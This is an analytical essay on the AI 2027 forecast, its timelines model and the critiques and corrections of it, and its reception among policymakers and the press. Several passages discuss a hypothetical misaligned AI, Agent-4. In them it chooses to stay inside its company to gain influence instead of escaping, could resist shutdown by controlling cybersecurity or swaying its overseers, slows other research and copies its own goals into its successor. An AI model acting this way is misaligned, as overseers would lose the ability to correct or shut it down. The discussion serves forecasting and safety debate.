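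Above a progress multiplier of 25, most of the gain comes from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting them. The team asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best researcher instead of the median one. The median answer was about six times, with a factor of 3.25 coming from taste. Two more jumps of that size multiply progress by 3.25², or about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that there is no evidence that taste stops improving just above the best humans. They are probably right, but eight people's impressions of their colleagues can't show how quickly an AI would improve beyond that level.

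### Objections and replies

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander divides the obstacles that skeptics expect into those that slow AI research, such as a shortage of chips, and those that slow the use of AI elsewhere, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. Slow adoption is a poor objection to the scenario's 2027 events, because they happen mostly inside one company's data centers. OpenBrain can use its best model for research even if hospitals and law firms don't buy it.

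The objection applies better to the robot economy of 2028 and 2029. AI 2027 answers that AIs would direct human workers at first, and that both governments would set up special zones where robots could build freely, for fear of falling behind. Lifland conceded to AXRP that the speed at which robots could multiply is hard to predict, and said the team had no strong view on the date of the takeover. Politics could also disrupt the scenario earlier. In the story, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain by July 2027, yet the president lets it continue because he fears China more than the voters. His decision is a guess about how one administration would act, and no trend line supports it.

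Several objections concern the speed of the takeoff. One, which Aschenbrenner had also faced, is that partial automation limits the speedup. If AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that an AI with better research taste would run more useful experiments, so a lab could progress faster even if each experiment took as long as before. The reply is correct, but it makes the forecast depend even more on research taste.

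Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argued that returns to research effort are too low for an intelligence explosion. The dispute is over r, the number of times the value of an AI's work doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. Erdil and Barnett thought r was probably near or below 1 after accounting for experiments and data, and they expected software efficiency to grow less than tenfold before progress slowed. Tom Davidson, who built an influential economic model of AI takeoff, estimated r at 1.2, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply about 4.

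They defend the higher number by arguing that the usual measurements count only how little compute new methods need to reproduce old results, and miss abilities that the old methods could never reach. Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, could study for billions of years without matching the best chess program. The example shows that such abilities exist, but not that counting them raises r to 4. In any case, r would fall as software approached its limits.

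*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents the team's new model. Lifland later told AXRP that his median estimate for the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence was two years, with about a 20% chance of more than ten. The scenario's nine months is faster than that median.

Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, asked why Agent-4 could align its successor if alignment was so hard for people. Lifland answered that Agent-4 would apply perhaps a thousand times as much high-quality thought to the problem, would deliberately slow other research to gain time, and might find it easier to copy its own goals than to instill someone else's. The first reason follows if the takeoff forecast is right, but the last is speculative, as Lifland acknowledged.

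Agent-4, the scenario's hostile AI, stays at OpenBrain, though many people imagine such an AI would try to escape. Lifland argued that if it escaped, it would have few chips and might get caught, whereas at OpenBrain it can advise the most powerful people in the world. This is persuasive as long as one company is far ahead. The team made OpenBrain dominant because OpenAI seemed to lead when they began writing in early 2024, and kept it that way because changing it would have meant reworking the whole story. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely. Several strong companies could monitor each other's AIs, but they might also take more risks to stay ahead.

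A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only a month behind. It also departs from the slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. That shutdown is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plot, because by then Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity and much of its daily work, and so should have a good chance of influencing the committee or protecting itself. The shutdown is plausible only if Agent-4 is much better at AI research than at internal politics, or if the committee acts before Agent-4 finds out.

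An AI takeover would not necessarily lead to human extinction. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill everyone at under 50%, and said many of his co-authors had put it close to 50% when they wrote the story. Keeping people alive would take very little of such an AI's resources, so even a slight concern for them might be enough for it to spare them.

In AI 2027, China lags behind and catches up by stealing. Brundage has a higher opinion of what autocratic countries could build, which suggests that China could do more by itself. AI 2027 attributes the lag to a shortage of chips rather than a lack of talent, and describes DeepCent's work as very impressive for the computing power it has. It also argues in a footnote that DeepSeek's R1 made China look closer than it was. R1 came out about a month after the OpenAI model it rivaled, but OpenAI had probably had something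 comparable for months.

AI 2027 depicts both the United States and China as aggressors. The United States launches cyberattacks on DeepCent and plans strikes on Chinese data centers, and when China shows interest in an arms control treaty in August 2027, Washington doesn't pursue one. A month later, OpenBrain's leaders must decide whether to pause, and they fear that pausing alone would let China control the future. They face that choice partly because their government passed up the chance to negotiate a pause by both countries.

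## The timelines model behind AI 2027 and the dispute over it

The takeoff forecast starts from full automation of coding in March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), another supplement to AI 2027, estimated how likely that was. Nikola Jurkovic was at Harvard and was a part-time intern at METR. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch added their own estimates.

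They were all forecasting the Superhuman Coder, an AI agent that has to be fast and skilled. A company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The agents only have to write the code for experiments, not decide which experiments to run. The forecast also assumes that no war, disaster or government slowdown gets in the way. Lifland and Jurkovic calculated the date by two methods.

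### Extending the time horizon

The first method starts from METR's measurement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. From METR's data, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, a compromise between the seven-month doubling time since 2019 and shorter doubling times based on fewer models.

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about how long the horizon had to become. Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough, while Lifland's median was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. (These figures are in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year.) Lifland thought six months would be enough on real projects, but he raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and because the people METR timed were neither the best in the field nor familiar with the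 code.

If H₀ is the starting horizon and T is the doubling time, exponential growth gives a horizon after t months of

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

In the superexponential version, each doubling takes a fixed share α less time than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic set α at 10%, so the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

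t = T + T(1 − α) + T(1 − α)² + … = T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

Solving this for n gives the horizon:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With α at 10%, the exponent is about −6.6. Because the exponent is negative, the horizon becomes infinite when the expression in the first brackets falls to zero. This happens after T/α months, or 45 months with these numbers.

| Horizon reached, starting from 15 minutes in March 2025 | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
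|---|---|---|---|
| About a month and a half (Jurkovic's requirement) | 10 | 45 months, December 2028 | 29 months, August 2027 |
| Ten years (Lifland's requirement) | 16.3 | 73 months, April 2031 | 37 months, April 2028 |
| Infinite | | Never | 45 months, December 2028 |

The two curves start from the same horizon and the same doubling time but reach Lifland's requirement three years apart. Lifland gave each curve a probability of 45% and left 10% for growth that slows. Jurkovic gave 50% to exponential growth, 40% to superexponential and 10% to slowing.

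They then added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one because labs have better models in-house than they have released. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. This shortened the wait under every curve and made even the "exponential" one grow faster than exponentially in calendar time. They ran the calculation many times, drawing most of the inputs at random from ranges. Lifland's median was August 2027.

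### Starting from a saturated benchmark

Lifland put more weight on the second method. It begins with RE-Bench, a METR test in which people and AIs do realistic AI research engineering, such as making a training program run faster. The best AI score was about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic defined the test as saturated at 1.5, their estimate of what the best human could average with eight hours per task. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, assuming a ceiling of around 2, and projected that AIs would reach 1.5 sometime in 2026.

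An AI that did this well on RE-Bench would still be unable to do much of what a lab's engineers can. The forecasters listed these gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.

| What the AI must still learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
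| Work without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Work on a lab's own specialized projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Do all this cheaply and fast enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

AI help with research then shortens these totals. Lifland's median by this method was December 2028. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, FutureSearch's account of its own forecast, gives a median of January 2032 from the same method with different inputs, and November 2033 after considering everything else.

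Most of the numbers in the table are guesses, as their explanations make clear. For the gap about working without tests, Lifland guessed three ranges, asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine them, and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months because it "seems roughly right". A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027*, a LessWrong post, objected that this way of forecasting has a bad record, since people tend to discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks had been much further from the real goal. The row for anything left out allows for undiscovered gaps, but nobody has a good way to estimate their size.

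### The physicist's objections

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the model's equations and code, and argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) that the model had little support from theory or data. Lifland checked the post for factual errors before it was published, and he and Kokotajlo replied in a comment. The AI Futures Project published a much longer answer in December, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

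titotal's main target was the superexponential curve. When titotal entered 2030 into the equation, the answer was a negative number with an imaginary part, because the curve had already passed infinity. An equation can break down eventually and still be a good approximation for a few years, as titotal acknowledged. But Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen the 10% without explaining why, and had entered it as a fixed value with no uncertainty. With 5% instead, the curve would reach Lifland's ten-year requirement 14 months later.

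The formula for the date of infinity, T/α, also leaves out the starting horizon. When a Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for the Superhuman Coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date still fell in 2026. The December reply answers this seemingly absurd result well. If doublings get faster as the horizon grows, an AI with a shorter horizon should also have a longer doubling time, but the user left the doubling time unchanged. Going back from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds takes about 36 halvings. If each earlier doubling took longer in the same proportion, the first would have taken 16 years, and the whole climb to 15 minutes about 160.

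Using the curve at all is harder to defend, but the team gives two reasons for it. First, METR measures tasks by how long people take to do them, so an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Second, long tasks depend mostly on planning and on catching one's own mistakes, and these skills carry over from one long task to another better than specialized knowledge does. Doubling the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore be easier than doubling it from one minute to two.

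titotal doubted that this applies to language models, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. In the discussion under the post, titotal also pointed out that near the end the curve goes from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks. AI help with research can't explain the jump, since the model counts that separately, and a lab could hardly gather much more data or computing power in five weeks.

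The team's reasons support the claim that the curve eventually bends upwards, but not that it was already bending in 2025, when the horizon was 15 minutes. Lifland's intuition was that the effect becomes substantial when horizons reach weeks or months. He concluded that the formula was too aggressive at short horizons, but couldn't find a better one that was as simple. Even so, the team said in December that it should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45%.

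It withdrew a third reason entirely. Lifland and Jurkovic had written that the delay between finishing a model and releasing it had shrunk, and that accounting for this would make growth look more superexponential. titotal showed that it would do the opposite. If labs once held models back for seven months and now hold them back for one, release dates make progress look faster than it was.

### Running the model backwards

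A model of steady trends should also describe the recent past, so titotal ran this one backwards. It implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. For 2022, the model multiplied research speed by about 0.6 to account for AI, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. The superexponential curve also fitted METR's past measurements badly.

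The team traced much of this to a programming error. In Lifland's median estimates, AI made algorithmic research 1.1 times as fast in 2025, and a Superhuman Coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. He had meant to interpolate the gain above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5. At the midpoint, the gain would be √(0.1 × 7.5) = 0.87, for a multiplier of 1.87. The code instead interpolated the full multipliers, which gave √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Algorithms accounted for half of all progress in the model, so total progress at the midpoint ran at about twice the 2024 pace instead of about 1.4 times.

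Correcting the error moved the median nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit the past much better, but the exponential curve fit the oldest models worse. The team admitted that the improvement was partly luck, because nobody had run the model backwards before publishing it.

Even a good fit to the data would have settled little, because METR had measured only 11 models. titotal drew six curves that could each be said to match the data if one accepted some argument for ignoring certain points. Depending on the curve, a Superhuman Coder would arrive in under a year, in ten years, at some date in between, or never. The AI 2027 team said it agreed with this section of titotal's critique and would have been happy to publish it on its own blog.

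titotal also found that the code made no use of the S-shaped curve fitted to the RE-Bench scores. Each forecaster had typed in a date for saturation instead. Lifland and Jurkovic had listed their dates, so they hadn't hidden this, but a reader could easily have thought the dates came from the data. When titotal fitted the curve without assuming a ceiling, it showed AI scores already close to their maximum. The team reasonably objected that METR's own reference solutions score higher than that. It also basically agreed that the RE-Bench step had no point, and later dropped it.

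### The graph that did not come from the model

The AI 2027 website illustrated its forecast with a graph of METR's data and a curve rising steeply towards 2027. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. The graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and leaving out the two oldest models made the fit look better.

Lifland confirmed that he had drawn a simplified curve rather than taking one from the model, and had set the 15% so that the curve would reach the Superhuman Coder at roughly the date in the story. He had meant to replace it with a real run of the model but ran out of time. After publication, Alexander and Kokotajlo posted versions of the graph that included newly released AI models. They said the new points seemed to support AI 2027's prediction, although Kokotajlo warned that it was "way too early to call".

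While preparing the December reply, the team found that even the simplified curve was wrong. The code had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. The published curve therefore lay at the edge of what the model produced, even among runs that reached a Superhuman Coder in March 2027.

The team apologized but thought titotal had made too much of the mistake. Typical runs with the right end date had lower horizons in 2025 than the graph showed, so the new models would have been ahead of those runs, which would have been stronger evidence for fast progress. This is correct, but people used the graph to check whether AI 2027's forecast fitted the data, and Lifland had chosen the curve's steepness to give the right date.

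Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, mostly in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which delayed the first method's median by 13 months. Together, the fixes prompted by Johnson and titotal and a few of the team's own moved that median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

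The team paid each critic $500 and added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment. It still rejected titotal's broader conclusion that people shouldn't make life decisions based on "shoddy toy models". The team argued that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about the future of AI, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. That is a good reason to build such models, but it doesn't excuse a presentation that made this one look more rigorous than it was.

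### The model that replaced it

At the end of December 2025, the team released the AI Futures Model, which covers both the time until coding is automated and the takeoff afterwards. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

The main inputs are forecasts of a lab's computing power and staff, along with estimates of how coding ability and research taste improve as effective compute grows. In the original model, the speedup from AI simply climbed along a preset path, from 1.1 to 8.5 in Lifland's version. In the new one, it comes out of a loop:

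1. More effective compute produces AIs that are better at coding and at choosing experiments.
2. These AIs add to the work of the human researchers, who still need chips to run experiments.
3. The research produces better algorithms, which raise effective compute again.

Each improvement in algorithms takes more research than the last, so the loop can speed up or fade depending on the inputs. The model still allows superexponential growth in time horizons, but as a function of effective compute rather than calendar time, so horizons grow more slowly if the chip supply grows more slowly. Lifland's median estimate is that each doubling of the time horizon takes 8% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the last.

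The loop can't produce a date without an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The team first estimated this from METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this approach had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether it would be finite, and people still disagree about superexponential growth, which can change the answer enormously.

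In August 2026 they added two alternatives. They favor coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading labs. They also published a version simple enough to check by hand, which assumes that the gain, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the gain would double every five months, and that an Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

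The arithmetic is more transparent than the old model's, but estimates of today's uplift differ widely. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, and probably overestimated it. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 today gives a forecast of May 2029, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. The doubling time is uncertain too. Anthropic's surveys implied about two months, or three and a half after correcting for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, who had the impression that growth was slower.

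The other alternative uses revenue, which companies can count far more accurately than uplift, but customers pay for many things besides coding. Lifland and colleagues were surprised that all three methods gave similar dates and found this somewhat encouraging. It would be more encouraging if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The three forecasters also decide for themselves how much weight to give each method. Their August update lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs by accounting for a lab's need to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms.

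### Where 2027 came from

The team chose 2027 for the takeoff before the timelines model reached its published form, since METR didn't publish its time horizon data until March 2025, a few weeks before AI 2027 came out. In the discussion under titotal's post, a team member, evidently Kokotajlo, explained that they chose the year because "at the time we were writing, that was my median".

So the date came from judgement, and the team used the model to check it. Lifland wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 in significant part because of the model. But the check was not independent, because Lifland said he had probably chosen inputs that fitted his existing beliefs to some extent, despite trying not to. His median and FutureSearch's differed by about three years on the same method, so the result depended largely on who supplied the inputs.

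The model does support the weaker claim that a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 was a serious possibility. The probability was still about 30% after the corrections. Lifland estimated that it would stay above 10% even for someone who ruled out superexponential growth but accepted the team's other choices.

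## Who read the two texts, and what policymakers did with them

Few of the people who argued about AI 2027 had worked through its timelines model. Most knew the story, and many knew it only from interviews and videos. A few weeks after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that almost a million people had visited the website and that 166,000 had watched his and Alexander's interview with Dwarkesh Patel. In August 2026 Rodriguez and Cox described the scenario as "read by millions". Nobody can check that figure, because website visits don't show how many people read the 71-page document.

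The range of the audience is better documented than its size. In those first weeks Kokotajlo appeared on Hard Fork, a New York Times technology podcast, and talked to the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. He and Lifland also spoke to Lawfare, whose readers work on national security law. Members of the team gave talks at Harvard, at the Federation of American Scientists and at OpenAI, the company Kokotajlo had left in protest. The website stayed reachable in China without special software, but most Chinese posts about it drew few views. Several of those posts gave the same wrong page count, which suggests the writers had copied from one another.

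There seems to be no comparable count for Situational Awareness, so the evidence of its reach is mostly how particular people responded to it. Kannegieter criticized it at length in Lawfare two months after it came out. Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, shared it online. A commenter in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspected that her sharing it mattered more than any official report, given how much weight Donald Trump puts on personal loyalty. In finance, the clearest sign is that investors put money into the fund Aschenbrenner started in 2024. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, were among the first to back it.

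### What Vance said

The most senior known reader of AI 2027 is JD Vance, the American vice president. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Douthat's next guest was Vance, in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*.

Douthat asked Vance how likely an AI-driven economic revolution was during his term, and how much he worried about the harms, since the previous guest had predicted imminent doom. Vance was relaxed about jobs. He said there were more bank tellers now than when the cash machine was invented, accepted that he was predicting "a relatively slow pace of change", and thought AI might let truck drivers sleep more and earn more. He was more worried about teenagers who prefer chatbots to other people, and about a world with no cybersecurity in which AI also disrupts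 communications in space. He then said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," but added that he hadn't listened to the podcast.

Vance didn't name AI 2027 or Kokotajlo, but he almost certainly meant that paper. Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance said he didn't know. He wondered whether China would keep going if the United States paused, leaving Americans "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He also said that the American government wasn't equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped Pope Leo would.

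Some readers took this as proof that AI 2027 had failed, because Vance had read it and still thought of a pause mainly as a risk of losing to China. Others found it remarkable that he didn't reject a pause outright, since Washington had treated new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade. The interview offers little support for either reading. Vance's worries about chatbots did not come from AI 2027, and his expectation of slow change contradicts it. His fear of a one-sided pause is the same fear that stops the president from restraining OpenBrain in the story, but he could have heard it from almost anyone in his own government.

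### The call for a Manhattan Project

The policy most often linked to Situational Awareness is a recommendation that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made it five and a half months after Situational Awareness was published. It is the first recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the Commission's annual report. Specifically, the Commission proposed that Congress should let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress should also have the secretary of defense give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill the government's orders ahead of all others.

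Like the Commission, Aschenbrenner had compared the coming effort to the Manhattan Project and argued from competition with China. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), a commenter called akash thought the essays had probably been influential. Another, Habryka, worried that the effective altruism community shared the responsibility because it had helped form Aschenbrenner's ideas. Neither claimed to know how the Commission had reached its decision.

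A citation, testimony or a participant's account would be evidence of influence, but the Commission cited no source for the recommendation. In Martina and Tong's (2024) Reuters report on it, Commissioner Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, defended it on other grounds, saying that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power and that "China is racing towards AGI". The chapter also draws on a hearing that the Commission held in February 2024, four months before the essays appeared. The hearing shows that the Commission was already interested in technology competition with China, but not that it already had a plan for AGI.

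The Commission's proposals give some reason to doubt that it borrowed closely from Aschenbrenner's essays. His most urgent advice was to guard the labs' secrets, and he wanted a lead partly so that researchers could slow down for safety. The Commission's proposed steps include neither idea. The Commission also defined AGI differently, as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains that would also surpass the sharpest minds at every task, whereas Aschenbrenner required only an AI that could do an AI researcher's job. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), published in the newsletter Obsolete, pointed out that the Commission's definition contradicts itself, and identified references to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed and a sentence calling OpenAI a model. Somebody who had studied Aschenbrenner's essays would probably have avoided those mistakes. The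 essays may well have made the phrase "Manhattan Project" more familiar in Washington, but that is much less than producing the recommendation.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a plan for how the government could secure a superintelligence project, mentions Aschenbrenner by name. According to the plan, people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before the idea "hit the mainstream" with his essays, which credits him with publicizing the idea rather than originating it. Work on the plan took twelve months, so it must have begun at about the time the essays came out.

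### Other candidates for influence

Some US policy went against Aschenbrenner's advice, so counting only the policies that match it overstates his influence. He had warned against building the most important clusters in Middle Eastern dictatorships, asking, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that in November 2025 the Trump administration authorized 70,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company HUMAIN. A data center complex planned to reach 5 GW was also under construction in the United Arab Emirates. The government may have accepted his view that AI would be enormously important but still wanted the Gulf's money and electricity.

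AI 2027 has an equally mixed record. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. Max Harms, who liked most of Kokotajlo and colleagues' work, said they expected too much sanity from Trump's AI policy. They cited the H20 decision as a sign that the administration could accept good advice about AI, but didn't claim to have given that advice. By the summer the administration was preparing to allow the sales after all.

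The AI 2027 team could have affected policy through its tabletop exercise, which it ran for people who work on AI policy and invited more of them to join. Such exercises could change what an official thinks is possible without leaving a trace in any law, so they aren't evidence that a law came from AI 2027.

### Fiction or forecast

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and a persistent critic of claims about imminent AGI, called AI 2027 a work of fiction. In one sense AI 2027 is openly fictional, since OpenBrain and its models are invented. His criticism matters if he means that the dates and events are no better supported than a novelist's. The published supplements partly answer that criticism by giving reasons for many of the numbers, but the reasoning relies on intuition at the most important points.

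The AI 2027 team invited skeptics to bet against its forecasts, so it stands to lose money if it is wrong. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no AI would reach the team's Superhuman Coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, bet that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 story. In April 2028, he will pay the team $800 if he is wrong or receive $100 if he is right. The judges will be some combination of the three best AIs at the time and three named people, including the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock.

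At those odds, the team makes money on average if its chance of winning is above one in nine. But the team member who announced the bet joked that they were "basically giving money away to Jan", which implies he thought the chance was lower. Although the joke wasn't a considered forecast, it is striking because the document's credibility rested partly on the accuracy of the 2021 story.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the most influential alternative in the same month as AI 2027. In *AI as Normal Technology* they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. After a method is invented, people have to build useful products on it and organizations have to change how they work, which is usually the slowest step. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings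 and their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to keep control of AI by familiar means such as audits and limits on what a system may do. They also feared that policies designed to stop superintelligence would put too much power in a few hands.

The AI Futures Project answered in a post called *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its best reply to the argument from slow adoption is still Alexander's point that AI research happens inside the labs. The two sides later wrote a joint article, *Common Ground*, and found that they agreed on a good deal. Both thought AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a form of AGI much stronger than anything available, and that AI would not be a normal technology if somebody built one soon. They therefore disagree about whether such a system is near. Neither a hospital's slow adoption of today's chatbots nor a high benchmark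 score is much evidence on that question.

Other critics accepted more of the scenario but thought society would slow it down. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar calculated that Trump's tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data center by 15–17%. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that the computation behind the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, losing 17% of the computation would cause a delay of about six weeks, so tariffs alone would hardly affect the forecast. They conceded that a full recession might be a bigger problem.

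Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, made a more serious objection. He argued that investors and governments were gambling on AI and would stop paying for ever larger projects unless companies could show successful products. The team answered that the intelligence explosion would take only about a year, and that private demonstrations would keep investors interested for that long. They cited Safe Superintelligence, which was worth $30 billion without having released a product. Their answer is convincing for a one-year takeoff but less so for the two years that Lifland later gave as his median, and it doesn't apply if the money runs out before the takeoff starts.

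The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the team had underestimated how angry people would be about AIs that can hack on their own. The team stood by its forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 poll, because it expected the most frightening abilities to stay secret and considered the poll hard to move. Just 1% had recently named climate change, even though far more people worry about it.

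### The charge that the texts feed a race

The guest on *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, accused both texts of helping to "hyperstition" the race between America and China. A hyperstition is a story that comes true because people act on it.

The Commission's recommendation shows how this could happen. The newsletter Obsolete searched the report's 793 pages for evidence that China was racing towards AGI and found none. The only mentions of AGI were a handful in the recommendations themselves. Obsolete compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four, while the United States had dozens. Seth, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the newsletter had offered too little evidence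 of its own about China's intentions, but he agreed about the danger. He suspected that China was then deciding whether to race, based partly on how hostile America appeared.

This criticism applies much more to Aschenbrenner than to Kokotajlo and his co-authors. He wanted America to win, and he answered that China would notice the importance of AGI anyway. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* raises a separate doubt about whether an effort to build a handful of atomic bombs is a sensible model for organizing AGI research. A secret weapons program is a poor fit for a technology that companies would sell to millions of customers, although huge data centers do resemble the factories of the 1940s.

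In AI 2027, by contrast, the race itself gets people killed. But a reader can take in the danger from China and ignore the rest, as Vance's answer about a pause suggests. Critics who wanted policymakers to consider slowing down argued that, given a choice between a pause and an American lead, policymakers will always choose the lead. AI 2027 does offer a way out in its slowdown ending, but OpenBrain still has to beat China before the two countries make a deal. The authors' later plan for a delay until 2040 centers instead on an agreement between the two governments.

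One complaint is that a detailed account of the end of the world may make people fatalistic. The AI Futures Project also wrote a hopeful ending and followed the scenario with a post called *What you can do about AI 2027*. Another worry is that AIs trained on stories about treacherous AIs will learn to behave like them. The project wrote that it wasn't worried about this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. One more scenario probably adds little to a century of stories about rebellious machines, and companies could remove such texts from their training data if they proved harmful.

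### How the press handled the date

The New York Times ran Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Douthat called him "Herald of the Apocalypse", which made him sound like a prophet, although his median forecast was already 2028. A headline has little room for a probability distribution, but the authors had also chosen a year for their own title and benefited from the attention it brought.

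Readers who had taken 2027 as a firm prediction saw any later date as a retreat. The team released its new model on 31 December 2025, and in early January The Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. Other newspapers ran similar stories. Confusion between modes and medians made a real but modest change look as if the forecast had collapsed.

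The AI Futures Project published its correction, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings", on 27 January, about three weeks after The Guardian's article. The correction has 48 likes on the archive page of the project's blog, compared with 170 for the post announcing the new model.

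## 2024 to 2026: how essays by sitting lab chiefs compare

The people who run the leading labs also write essays about where AI is going. The best-known ones from 2024 and 2025 were rosier and vaguer than the work of former employees, as you might expect from chief executives with investors and customers to reassure. That description doesn't fit what Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in 2026. By September he was asking his whole industry to slow down, as critics outside the labs had done since 2023.

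### From cures to warnings

In *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about a thousand words from September 2024, Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", because AI had kept improving as companies spent more on it. He worried that without enough chips and energy, AI would become a tool for the rich and something countries fight over. In *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, he wrote that the takeoff had already started but would not feel dramatic, because people soon get used to each new wonder and ask for the next.

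Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, is much longer and more careful. He avoided the term AGI and defined "powerful AI" instead. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, use a computer as a person does, and work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. A company could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asked what it could achieve in its first five to ten years if everything went well.

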